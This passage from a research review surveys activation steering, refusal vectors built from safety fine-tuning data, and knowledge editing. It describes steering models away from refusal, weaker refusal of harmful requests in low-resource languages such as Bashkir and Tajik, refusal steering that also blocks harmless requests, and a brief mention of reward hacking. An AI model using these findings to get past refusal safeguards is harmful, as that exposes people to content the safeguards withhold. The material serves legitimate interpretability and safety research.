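Each observation is one dataset at one layer, so each dataset contributes many related points. The correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio was still 0.74 across models after Bhattarai and Alhanai removed average differences either between datasets or between layers.

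Some of this correlation may come from the length of $\mu$ alone. The slope measures the response to one multiple of $\mu$, and a longer vector gives a bigger push, so any measure that includes the length should predict the slope to some degree. On the personality datasets, the squared length alone had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.72 with the slope in the Qwen and Gemma models. In the two Llama models, that correlation was close to zero, at −0.03 and 0.12, but the full ratio still reached 0.70 and 0.65, so length cannot be the whole explanation. Directional agreement, which ignores length, predicts the slope nearly as well as the full ratio.

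To find out what the signal-to-noise ratio measures, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations by mixing a target feature, whose true direction they knew, with a random selection of background features. They computed the steering vector in the usual way and measured its cosine similarity to the true direction. Over 6,000 runs, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the ratio. Its correlation with the number of background features active at once was much weaker, at −0.33.

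A high ratio is therefore a good sign that averaging has recovered the direction that distinguishes the examples. But the test used artificial data, with no later layers or behaviour, so it cannot show that this direction affects a model's answers.

#### Separation is different from training coverage

Both predictors describe examples that an operator chose after the model was trained. Questions that are ambiguous or combine several behaviours under one label may produce poorly separated activations, even on a subject that was common in the training text. Activations may also be well separated on a rare subject if the questions contrast it cleanly. Neither study measured how much training text resembled its prompts.

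Coverage could still influence separation, because varied training on a concept might lead a model to represent it more consistently, as the diversity hypothesis from the CoinRun work predicts. Testing this would require training models on different data and steering them with the same examples. A related experiment could build the vector from text the model was trained on.

The predictors also give one number for a whole dataset, or for a dataset at one layer. An operator can use them to identify which behaviours are likely to be hard to steer, but not which prompts steering will fail on.

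### Well-separated vectors that work backwards

A vector with good separation can still push behaviour in the wrong direction. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied vectors for individual attention heads, the components of a layer that gather information from other parts of the text. Some of these vectors distinguished positive from negative examples very well but reduced the target behaviour when added and increased it when subtracted. This was the average effect over many prompts, whereas Tan and Braun measured anti-steering on individual prompts. Torop, Masoomi and Dy found such vectors in all three models they tested, for concepts including short-sightedness and corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction.

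The team identified these inverted vectors without generating any text. They steered one head and looked at later heads that also detect the concept. The later heads responded as though the concept were more present after ordinary steering, but as though it were absent after steering with an inverted vector. Reversing the sign of the inverted vectors improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9 to 138 per cent.

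This result limits what separation can predict. It does not contradict the correlations above, which come from steering the output of a whole layer. A direction may help detect a concept because it accompanies the concept, even if later layers use the direction for something else. Torop and colleagues regard the later heads' response as a symptom of this, not its explanation.

Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, found that one vector can also have opposite effects on two kinds of prompt. The prompts state facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", then ask about one of the two people. Shu found a direction in the activations that represents how the two facts are related, whichever person the question concerns. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the same vector at the same strength had opposite effects on which fact the model selected, depending on the prompt's format. One format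 had the answers orange and purple, and the other had red and blue and mapped words to answers differently.

The weights, vector and strength were identical, so the difference must come from how the later layers respond to the vector on each kind of prompt, as the sensitivity formula allows. In Llama-3.2-1B, Shu found that paths running only through attention heads pushed the selection one way, while paths that also ran through MLP layers partly cancelled that push. A weak overall effect can therefore be the sum of two stronger, opposing effects, and a modest change in the prompt might change which one is larger. The two formats differed in both their answer words and their structure, so the experiment does not show which difference reversed the effect.

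### Methods that adapt to the input

If the right intervention differs between prompts, an obvious remedy is to let it depend on the input. Existing methods adapt whether to steer, how strongly, or in which direction.

The simplest method switches a fixed vector on and off. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced it to stop a refusal vector from making a model refuse every request. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) explains that the method uses a condition vector, which represents the context in which the operator wants to steer, such as harmful requests, and a behaviour vector, which represents the response. The method adds the behaviour vector only if the activations are similar enough to the condition vector. This avoids side effects on other prompts, but if the behaviour vector does not work on a particular harmful request, the method can at best leave that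 request unsteered.

Other methods vary the strength. *GAPS* (2026) describes one that scales the vector by the output of a trained probe, and itself decides separately for each activation, at each generated token, whether to steer. Activation capping, which Meek and colleagues used against reward hacking, is another example. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) computes the strength from the current activations $h$:

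$$\tilde{h} = h + \big(c \cdot [h,\,1]\big)\,d$$

The method keeps the steering direction $d$ fixed and learns a second vector, $c$, which determines the strength. Appending 1 to $h$ allows a constant strength, so ordinary steering is a special case. The strength can also be negative, so if anti-steerable prompts can be identified from their activations, the method could reverse the vector on those prompts and steer them correctly. It cannot help where $d$ has no effect in either direction.

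The most flexible methods also change the direction. Li, Li and Huang (2026) argue in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models* that the direction that strengthens a concept varies across activation space. They therefore replace the fixed vector with a vector field, which gives each point its own direction, so the edited activation becomes $h + \alpha\,v(h)$.

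Suppose that on one prompt, the preference for the target answer rises by 2 for each unit added to the first activation and by 1 for each unit added to the second. On another prompt, it falls by 1 for each unit added to the first activation and rises by 2 for each unit added to the second. Adding the fixed vector (1, 0) raises the preference by 2 on the first prompt and lowers it by 1 on the second. A vector field could instead assign (0, 1) to the second prompt, raising the preference by 2.

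*Learning to Steer* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, obtains such directions by adding a pair of contrasting instructions to each input and subtracting the resulting activations. Suitable instructions are not available for every new input, so it then trains a predictor to supply the vector from the context. *IDEEA* (2026) avoids training by matching the input's activations to clusters. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that moves the activations in several small steps and can take a different path for each token. It was the first learned method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench, a large benchmark of steering towards concepts. The learned paths were curved and varied between tokens, which suggests that a single straight step is a poor approximation for many concepts.

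#### A fixed vector that outperformed an adaptive method

Adapting the steering vector to each input does not help if the method learns from the wrong contrast. In the two-route gridworld described earlier, Poupart and colleagues compared their own method, Policy Gradient Steering, which builds a fixed vector, with several alternatives. One alternative, K-Steer, trains a classifier on the activations and uses its gradient to recalculate the steering vector for each input.

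| Method | Push depends on the input | Upper route, when steering up | Lower route, when steering down |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random vector | No | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Difference of means | No | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| K-Steer | Yes | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Policy Gradient Steering | No | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Further training of the weights | – | 0.86 | 0.92 |

K-Steer did no better than a random vector. Like the difference of means, it failed because the activations at the fork do not indicate which route will follow. Policy Gradient Steering achieved almost the same results when Poupart and colleagues gave it only one recorded run along each route.

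The comparison is not perfectly even, because Policy Gradient Steering edited two layers and the other activation methods edited one. Still, the agent clearly could respond to a fixed steering vector, so the problem was the difference-of-means vector, not the trained policy.

The researchers also applied the method to simulated football, where the opponent's style of play changes the situations a team meets. They fitted passing vectors for one team in matches against a single opponent, then tested each vector against four opponents. Every vector raised the average number of completed passes against all four, although results varied widely between matches. The vector fitted to matches with more passing was consistently the strongest. Here, the range of behaviour in the fitting data affected how well the vector worked, even though the policy's training was the same throughout.

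### Whether better vectors rescue the failed prompts

The gridworld result locates the fault for one decision in a small network. For language models, the best evidence comes from comparing different vectors on the same prompts. Braun built vectors for each behaviour from seven kinds of example, which differed in whether they contained an instruction, five worked examples or a filled-in answer. Some of the vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.07, but they performed similarly on average. Depending on the kind of example used, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29 to 43 per cent of the test prompts.

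Largely the same behaviours were hard to steer whichever kind of example the vector was built from, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of kinds. The correlations across individual prompts were much lower, and some were negative. If certain prompts failed because the later layers could not respond to the behaviour there, every vector should have failed on them, so many of these failures must depend on the vector. Some behaviours might be hard for every vector because of the model, but all seven vectors were averages of differences and could share the weaknesses of that method.

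The personality test by Xu and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that averaging caused the failure in at least one such case. Their three trained vectors did not adapt to the input, yet they produced the target answer at least 97 per cent of the time, so they must have worked on nearly all the prompts where the difference-of-means vector failed.

Increasing the strength of a poor vector is much less useful. According to *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at ordinary strengths barely affects the model on about a quarter of prompts. A strength of 8 almost always changes the model's preference between the answers, but the text often becomes incoherent or off-topic. The later layers can respond to steering on these prompts, but not to this vector at a strength that leaves the model usable.

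Average scores for adaptive methods do not show which prompts improved. Suppose a fixed vector raises the preference by 2 on 70 prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 30, for an average gain of 1.1. An adaptive method could increase the average gain to 1.8 by raising the preference by 3 on the same 70 prompts while still lowering it by 1 on the other 30. Another could raise it by 2 on the 70 and by 1 on the 30, which would correct every failure but give a slightly lower average of 1.7. Studies need to report results separately for the prompts on which the fixed vector failed. They should also count new failures on the other prompts, since Braun's results show that changing the vector can just change which prompts fail.

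A method that can choose a new direction for every prompt should make steering succeed on almost all of them in a multiple-choice test. This is because some small push to the activations will raise the preference for the target answer on any prompt, as long as the later layers respond to the edit at all. The size of the push each prompt needs, compared with the natural spread of activations on similar prompts, would be more informative than the number of successes. If some prompts needed a far larger push even in their best direction, the model itself would be harder to control on those prompts.

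Under the coverage hypothesis, sparse training could leave the later layers less responsive on unfamiliar prompts, so that even the best vector would need to be unusually large. It could also lead the model to represent the same behaviour along a different direction on those prompts, so that a fixed vector would fail but one adapted to the prompt would work at an ordinary size. To tell these apart, researchers would have to group prompts by how much similar text the model saw in training and find the smallest vector, in any direction, that produces the behaviour in each group.

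## Whether steering works better with the model's own training data

Steering could depend on whether the examples used to build a vector come from the model's training data, and on whether the prompts being steered resemble that data. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the source of the examples matters, using a model whose fine-tuning data are public. The evidence about prompts is less direct and comes mostly from comparing languages.

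### Refusal vectors from seven datasets

Safety fine-tuning teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so its data already contain the two contrasting groups needed to compute a difference-of-means vector. Bodin and colleagues call a vector built from a model's own fine-tuning data a "genesis vector".

Their main model, Tülu-3-8B, was trained on a public mixture of about 939,000 prompts. Three safety datasets, WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot, supplied about 111,000 of these. The team built one refusal vector from each of the three, using 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers. They built four more from data outside the mixture, including one from the CoCoNot rows that Tülu's developers had left out.

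As a control, they repeated the tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It started from the same pretrained model as Tülu but had different, undisclosed fine-tuning, which is not known to have included any of the seven datasets.

Their steerability score measures the share of prompts on which a vector can change the model's behaviour. The team excluded prompts on which the model already showed the target behaviour. For each remaining prompt, they tried a range of strengths and checked whether any produced a coherent answer with that behaviour. The score averages the success rates for steering towards refusal and away from it, so a vector that succeeds on every prompt in one direction and on 90 per cent in the other scores 0.95. A random direction scored 0.182 on Tülu. Tan and colleagues' slope instead measures the size of the response to each unit of strength.

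| Source of the vector | In Tülu's fine-tuning mixture | Score on Tülu | Score on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot, included rows | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, excluded rows | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

Steering vectors made from Tülu's training data worked better than the others, probably because those three datasets contain better contrasting examples. On Tülu, these vectors scored 0.924 to 0.990 and the others 0.730 to 0.977, an average advantage of 0.066. If they worked better because Tülu had trained on the examples, as the coverage hypothesis holds, the advantage should have been smaller on Llama, which had not. It was larger, at 0.090, and the datasets ranked in nearly the same order. Llama's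 undisclosed data could include similar text, but that would not explain why its advantage is larger than Tülu's.

The two CoCoNot vectors are the closest to a controlled comparison, because their refusals come from the same source and differ mainly in whether Tülu trained on them. They scored 0.924 and 0.928, so training on the refusals made no visible difference. But the comparison covers only half of each vector, because CoCoNot's compliant answers were not in Tülu's training mixture. When the team took both halves of a CoCoNot vector from that mixture, the score fell to 0.658 on Tülu and 0.552 on Llama, below all seven vectors in the table on both models.

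The average advantage also depends heavily on one weak dataset, Do-Not-Answer, without which it shrinks to 0.012 on Tülu. It comes entirely from steering away from refusal. In the other direction, all seven vectors made Tülu refuse at least 99 per cent of the prompts, which left no room for training data to help.

The source of the data may matter so little because many different vectors have much the same effect on refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built vectors from 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline, including dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond its abilities. The cosine similarity between two vectors was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of them raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and the ratio between the two increases was nearly the same for every vector.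 The vectors differed mainly in how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing details.

### Identifying likely training examples

Most developers do not publish their fine-tuning data, so Bodin and colleagues also tried to pick out likely training examples from a mixed pool. This is called membership inference. They used ten scores, of which the simplest is the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of a recorded answer:

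$$s(x, y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer. A model tends to assign higher probability to text it was trained on, so a high score suggests that the text was in the training data. Other scores measure how closely the answer matches the tokens the model would have chosen, or compare the model with a reference model. The most carefully controlled reference is a version of Tülu fine-tuned on the same mixture without the safety data.

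The scores ranked a refusal from Tülu's mixture above one from elsewhere 85 to 97 per cent of the time. That overstates how well they detect training, because the same test on Llama gave 66 to 88 per cent, and comparing the lengths of the two answers gave 81 per cent. Within WildGuardMix, where examples inside and outside the mixture share a style, the scores were right only 52 to 54 per cent of the time, close to chance. This suggests they mostly reflect the kind of text. Training does seem to have some effect, because the scores still worked better on Tülu than on Llama after the team removed the effects of length and other surface features.

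The team then ranked the pooled examples and built vectors from the 128 highest-ranked refusals and the 128 highest-ranked compliant answers. For comparison, they used the lowest-ranked examples and ten random subsets of the same size.

| Examples | Steerability on Tülu | Steerability on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 0.974–0.979 | 0.489–0.885 |
| Lowest-ranked | 0.941–0.973 | 0.915–0.937 |
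| Random, average of ten subsets | 0.966 | 0.943 |

On Tülu, selection beat the random subsets by 0.009 to 0.014. The 95 per cent interval for the largest gain, −0.001 to 0.029, includes zero. A large gain was hardly possible, because the random subsets already scored close to the maximum of 1 and about half of the refusals in the pool were training examples anyway.

On Llama, selection lowered the score by 0.058, to 0.454. In the worst case, the method chose 41 refusals from CoCoNot but only 5 compliant answers, and took most of the compliant answers from WildJailbreak. The resulting vector partly encoded the difference between the two datasets instead of the difference between refusing and complying.

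A dataset's similarity to the training data is also a poor guide to how well the vector made from it steers. On Tülu, the refusals in HH-RLHF had the lowest average on each of the six scores that the team broke down by dataset, yet HH-RLHF produced the second-best vector.

### Two propositions about training data

Bodin and colleagues support their approach with two mathematical results. Proposition 1 states conditions under which a genesis vector points in the most efficient direction. It assumes that the activations produced by the fine-tuning data form a single cloud whose density is constant on each ellipsoid around the mean. It also assumes that a flat boundary, perpendicular to one of the ellipsoid's axes, separates refusals from compliant examples.

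The difference between the two group averages then points along that axis. In the proof, every point has an equally likely mirror image on the other side of the axis, so the components perpendicular to the axis cancel out in the averages. Because the axis is perpendicular to the boundary, moving along it is the shortest way across. Crossing along a vector whose cosine similarity with the axis is $c$ takes $1/c$ times the distance. At 0.76, the average similarity between vectors from different datasets on Tülu, the distance would be about 31 per cent longer.

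The proof never uses the fact that the model trained on these examples. Any dataset that met the same conditions would give an equally efficient vector, so the proposition is a reason to prefer training data only if other data violate the conditions. It is also doubtful that refusal meets the conditions, which require the examples to form one elliptical cloud. Refusals and compliant examples would not do so if they formed two distinct clusters, as they tend to for behaviours that are easy to steer. The boundary also divides labelled examples, so crossing it need not change what the model does.

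The steerability score cannot test this well, because it allows any strength in the range. A better test is the smallest strength that changes the model's behaviour. On each of the five benchmarks, the median of this strength for Tülu differed by at most one step between the seven vectors, so the vectors from training data were not clearly more efficient. These medians include only the prompts on which a vector changed the model's behaviour.

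Proposition 2 concerns membership inference. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the pool are training examples, and selection keeps a fraction $t$ of these and a fraction $f$ of the rest. The activations of the other examples are assumed to follow the same distribution as those of training examples, plus independent noise with average $\mu_\varepsilon$. The proposition also assumes that selection does not change the average activation within either group. The errors in the estimated average of the training examples are then

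$$\text{before selection: } (1-\pi)\,\mu_\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{after selection: } \frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}\,\mu_\varepsilon$$

Selection reduces the error whenever $t$ is greater than $f$ and $\mu_\varepsilon$ is not zero. For example, suppose a pool has 500 training examples and 500 others, with $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$. Selection keeps 400 of the training examples and 50 of the others. The others' share falls from 50 per cent to 50/450, or 11.1 per cent, so the error falls to 11.1/50, or 22.2 per cent, of its original size.

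This result applies to refusals and compliant examples separately. The error in the steering vector shrinks by the same factor only if $\pi$, $t$ and $f$ are the same for both.

Bodin and colleagues tested the assumption about averages and found that it fails. When they ranked Llama's examples by one score, the top third of refusals lay about 1.5 standard deviations closer to the compliant side than the bottom third. For compliant examples, the difference was only 0.1. Selecting examples by score therefore introduced a new error, which may explain part of the damage on Llama. Even a perfect estimate of the training average would help only if training data gave a better vector, and the comparison of datasets gives little evidence that it does.

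### Prompts in languages with little safety training

Translating a steered prompt into another language changes how familiar it is to the model while keeping the request the same. Models are trained on far more text in English than in Bashkir, for example, and developers do most of their safety training in English and a few other widely used languages.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful requests into 13 languages and steered with a vector built from English examples. Adding the vector to Gemma-2-9B reduced the share of harmful requests it answered to zero in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where the models had refused least before steering and the share fell only from 58 to 28 per cent.

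Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested three more languages with few digital resources to see whether Yoruba was a special case. The table shows the effect of adding the English vector in Qwen2.5-14B. The last column is calculated from the published rates, which are treated as probabilities.

| Language | Harmful requests answered, no steering | With the English vector | Rise in log-odds of refusing |
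|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% | 3.4 |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 2.4 |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 2.7 |

After steering, the model still answered many more harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik than in Belarusian, but it had also started from a much lower refusal rate in those two languages. If the vector had raised the log-odds of refusal by 3.4 in all three languages, the model would still have answered about 19 per cent of the requests in Bashkir and 27 per cent in Tajik. The lower starting rate therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap. The rest suggests that the vector had a weaker effect in Bashkir and Tajik, as the coverage hypothesis predicts. These results come from one model with machine-translated prompts, and the Belarusian figure is sensitive to rounding.

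Ivanova also built vectors from examples in each language. The Bashkir and Tajik vectors did not reliably control refusal in any of the four languages tested, including their own, while the English vector had a clear effect in all four. Using examples in the same language as the prompts was less useful than using examples in a language in which the model already refuses reliably. The choice of layer may be part of the problem, since the Bashkir vector most closely resembled the English one in later layers than the one Ivanova used.

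Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, as a rough substitute for their share of training text. The refusal rates are averages over three models.

| Share of Common Crawl | Number of languages | Harmful requests refused |
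|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 10 | 87.9% |
| 0.1–1% | 7 | 78.9% |
| Below 0.1% | 6 | 43.9% |

A direction computed from the ten most common languages still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in the rarest languages, even where the models usually failed to refuse. But in those languages, the activations for harmful prompts lay less far along the direction. Adding the direction restored many refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, though the rarer languages needed more of it to reach their highest refusal rate.

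One would expect this if the later layers still work in rare languages but receive too weak a signal. A weak signal does not explain every failure, however. Aziz and colleagues developed a method that adds the direction only when a classifier judges a prompt harmful. The method had added the direction for 67.8 per cent of the harmful requests that Qwen still failed to refuse. For Gemma, the figure was 6.3 per cent, and most of the other failures were the classifier's mistakes. Different models can therefore fail for different reasons where coverage is poor.

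Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, are more pessimistic about how much of the English refusal signal survives in other languages. They compared the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, written $r_\ell$, with the same difference in English, $r_{\text{en}}$:

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

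The share was below 10 per cent in most combinations of language and model. The main exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at about 27 per cent.

A low share does not always contradict the finding that harmful prompts remain distinguishable. If harmful and harmless prompts are 10 units apart in English and 1 unit apart in Twi, Twi retains 10 per cent of the separation, but the two groups would still separate almost perfectly if each had a standard deviation of 0.2. This cannot explain negative values, such as −7 per cent for Amharic in Llama, where harmful prompts lay on the wrong side of harmless ones on average. The two teams used different layers and datasets, and Oppong and colleagues based their prompts on Do-Not-Answer, the source of the weakest vectors in the Tülu comparison. They also measured activations without steering, so their results do not show how the models would respond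 to stronger steering.

None of these studies separates the effect of safety training from that of general ability in a language. A model may respond weakly in Bashkir because its training data included few refusals in Bashkir or because it processes the language poorly. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model, one with Bashkir safety examples and one without, and then add the same English vector to both.

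### The same examples with a different training method

The training method can also affect steering. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models in three ways. The first was ordinary fine-tuning, which trained the models to imitate good answers. The second added written reasoning before each safety decision. The third, ORPO, trained them on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. ORPO used a different selection of prompts, so the first two methods give the cleaner comparison.

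In Gemma-2-9B, steering towards refusal reduced the share of adversarial harmful requests that succeeded by 8 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning and by 18.8 points after fine-tuning with reasoning. The success rates without steering were fairly close, at about 44 and 39 per cent on a larger set of prompts, so base probability is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the team selected the steered layers separately for each version, which may have contributed.

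Side effects depended more on the pretrained model. Steering modestly towards refusal lowered the ordinary fine-tuned Llama's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 35.5 to 16.5 per cent, whereas Gemma's accuracy stayed stable under all three methods. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Llama's representations of safety and general knowledge overlap more. Both models learned from the same training examples, so nobody could have predicted this difference from a record of those examples.

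Further training can even make a model harder to steer. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) applied an honesty-steering method to the checkpoints that OLMo-3-7B's developers released from each stage of training. In the branch trained as a general assistant, the steering score fell from 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.6 after preference training and 0.3 in the final model. That branch's safety data included WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot, the three datasets in Tülu's mixture. In the branch trained to reason at length, the score fell from 4.2 to 1.2, then rose to 6.4. *AntiPaSTO* proposes that later training narrows the range of a model's internal representations, but the rise in the reasoning branch does not fit that explanation.

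## Whether well-covered facts are easier or harder to edit

Several studies have found that facts that appear more often in a language model's training data are harder to edit. This is the opposite of what we would expect if training coverage made a network easier to control. Text that repeats a fact strengthens the model's tendency to give the old answer, which an edit has to overcome.

### Three ways to edit a fact

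Researchers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, such as France, capital and Paris. An edit replaces the answer. Tests often use a false replacement, such as Rome, so that the model can't already have learned it.

A targeted weight edit calculates the change from a formula. ROME, a widely used method, treats a weight matrix $W$ inside the network as a memory. As the model reads the last token of the subject's name, $W$ receives a list of activations $k$, called the key, and outputs $Wk$, which later layers use to produce the answer. The operator first searches for an output $v^*$ that makes the later layers give the new answer. In the notation of Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, ROME then changes the matrix by

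$$\Delta W = (v^* - Wk)\,\frac{k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

where $C$ summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces. For the edited key itself, the output moves all the way to $v^*$. For another key $k'$, the edit delivers only a share of that change:

$$\alpha = \frac{k^\top C^{-1}k'}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

This share should be large for a paraphrase and near zero for an unrelated subject. MEMIT extends the method to many edits at once and spreads them over several layers. AlphaEdit also restricts the change to directions that ordinary keys do not use.

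Fine-tuning trains the model further on text that contains the new answer. In a simple version, the operator trains one weight matrix to raise the probability of the answer's tokens. Other versions train on many questions and answers about the new fact.

In the third method, the operator puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For example, given the prompt "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", the model should continue with "Rome".

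### Measuring success

Green, Gaschi and colleagues (2025), in *BABELEDITS*, define four measures that most studies use in some form.

| Measure | What it tests | Example after changing France's capital to Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The edited question | "The capital of France is" should give Rome |
| Generality | Paraphrases | "Which city is France's capital?" should give Rome |
| Portability | Consequences | "Which river runs through France's capital?" should give the Tiber |
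| Locality | Unrelated facts | "The capital of Poland is" should still give Warsaw |

Studies also score edits differently. Verma and colleagues count an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. A model that gives Rome a probability of 3 per cent and Paris 2 per cent would pass, though it would rarely write either. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) requires the model to write the new answer and not mention the old one within 50 tokens.

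Models edited with recent methods almost always answer the edited question itself correctly. *EngramEdit* (2026), which stores edits in a separate memory, reports 49 failures after 5,000 edits, 48 of them among the 433 facts that shared updated parameters with another edit. Only one of the other 4,567 facts failed, so training coverage can have little effect on this measure. It can still affect how well an edit carries over to paraphrases, consequences and longer conversations.

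### Counting facts in the training text

Most studies of coverage have to guess what text a model was trained on. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained their own models on English Wikipedia and labelled the people, places and other entities it mentions. The labels include indirect mentions, so "the team" in an article about a Buffalo Bills player counts as a mention of the Buffalo Bills. For any two entities, the researchers can look up which training steps included a passage that mentions both.

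They tested edits made through the prompt on a model with one billion parameters, using checkpoints saved during six passes through the training data. The questions came from PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, and they kept only those that at least one checkpoint answered correctly. For each question, they chose up to 50 replacement answers of the same type as the original, each of which appeared with the subject in the training text. For example, Rome could replace Paris because some passages mention both France and Rome. An edit succeeded if the model gave the replacement.

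Gottesman and colleagues called a pair of entities low-frequency if the two appeared together in 1 to 10 training steps, and high-frequency if they did so in 100 or more. They labeled the subject's pairing with the original answer and its pairing with the replacement separately, which gave four groups. Edits succeeded more often when the subject had seldom appeared with the original answer and, to a lesser extent, when it had seldom appeared with the replacement.

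At the first checkpoint, after 10,000 training steps, edits succeeded 58 to 78 per cent of the time. After about one pass through the data, facts with strong associations became hard to edit. Facts with weaker associations also became harder to edit at first, then somewhat easier, then harder again near the end of training.

A competing preference for the old answer can explain why familiar facts are harder to edit through the prompt. Here $b$ is the log-odds of the new answer against the old one before the edit, and $\Delta$ is the amount the edit adds to $b$. If the statement in the prompt always gives $\Delta = 5$, the new answer reaches a probability of 0.88 for an obscure fact with $b = -3$, but only 0.05 for a familiar one with $b = -8$.

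The effect of the replacement is harder to explain, because text that often mentions France and Rome together might be expected to make Rome more plausible as an answer, not less. Such text may teach the model how the two are actually related. Or the comparison may partly measure the subject's popularity, since only a popular subject can appear a hundred times or more with many different entities. Comparing replacements for the same subject would help separate these explanations.

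Another test supports the idea that the strength of the old answer matters. Gottesman and colleagues counted how often each answer switched between right and wrong over six checkpoints. Facts that switched more often were easier to edit in the final model. The model probably scores an unstable answer only slightly above the alternatives, so a small edit can change it.

The new answer's overall frequency may have a different effect from how often it appears with the subject. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) examined examples by hand and found that edits tended to survive later fine-tuning when the new answer was a common word, such as "English" or "piano", and were more often lost when it was a rare one, such as "Lecanorales".

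### Studies of popular and obscure facts

Earlier work used popularity as a substitute for training frequency. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (Ma, Ju and colleagues, 2024) applied ROME and MEMIT to facts from CounterFact, a standard set of false edits. Success on the original wording remained high and fell only slightly as popularity rose, but success on paraphrases fell much further for the most popular facts. When popularity was measured by page views, paraphrase success for these facts was about 14 percentage points below average for ROME and 11 for MEMIT.

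Standard tests may make editing look easier than it is. Ma and colleagues found that many entities in editing datasets had roughly 100 to 1,000 page views a month, while those in ordinary question-answering datasets more often had 10,000 to 100,000. Their unedited Llama-2 model gave the original answer for only 57 per cent of the CounterFact facts, even with examples in the prompt. For the other facts, there may have been little existing knowledge for an edit to override.

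In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether edited models also get the logical consequences of an edit right. For instance, an edit that gives someone a new mother should also change who that person's siblings are. Their popular subjects had a Wikipedia page among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month from 2020 to 2022. They drew the comparison group from entities with widely varying numbers of recorded facts. The table shows how often models correctly answered questions about these consequences.

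| Model and method | Comparison group | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 53.8% | 5.5% |
| LLaMA, ROME | 54.3% | 22.0% |
| LLaMA, statement in the prompt | 71.1% | 57.2% |
| GPT-3, statement in the prompt | 69.0% | 31.0% |

These results cover only edits that succeeded on the edited question, and only consequences that the model had answered correctly before the edit. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on each edit. Strongly learned old answers to the follow-up questions could also contribute, but they cannot explain most failures. In a sample of 200 failures with ROME on LLaMA, the model gave the original answer in only 20.5 per cent of cases. More often it declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer.

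Newer methods still struggle with popular subjects. *SUIT* (2025) tested three methods on 100 edits to facts about such subjects, and none correctly answered more than 26 per cent of the questions about the edits' logical consequences. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns against comparing such scores directly. In its own tests, between 18 and 99 edits passed the initial check, depending on the model and method, so each score covered a different set of facts.

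#### Popular facts and accidental damage

A fact that is hard to edit deliberately can still be easy to damage by accident, because an edit has to produce one particular answer, while damage can produce any wrong one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this damage in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, using a graph of 432,562 facts. They fine-tuned four models on false replacements for some facts, then retested other facts that the models had answered correctly before, up to five links away from the replaced ones.

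In all four models, facts with popular answers were more likely to become wrong. Updates to popular facts also tended to cause more errors elsewhere, although this pattern was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that popular facts share internal pathways with more of the model's other knowledge.

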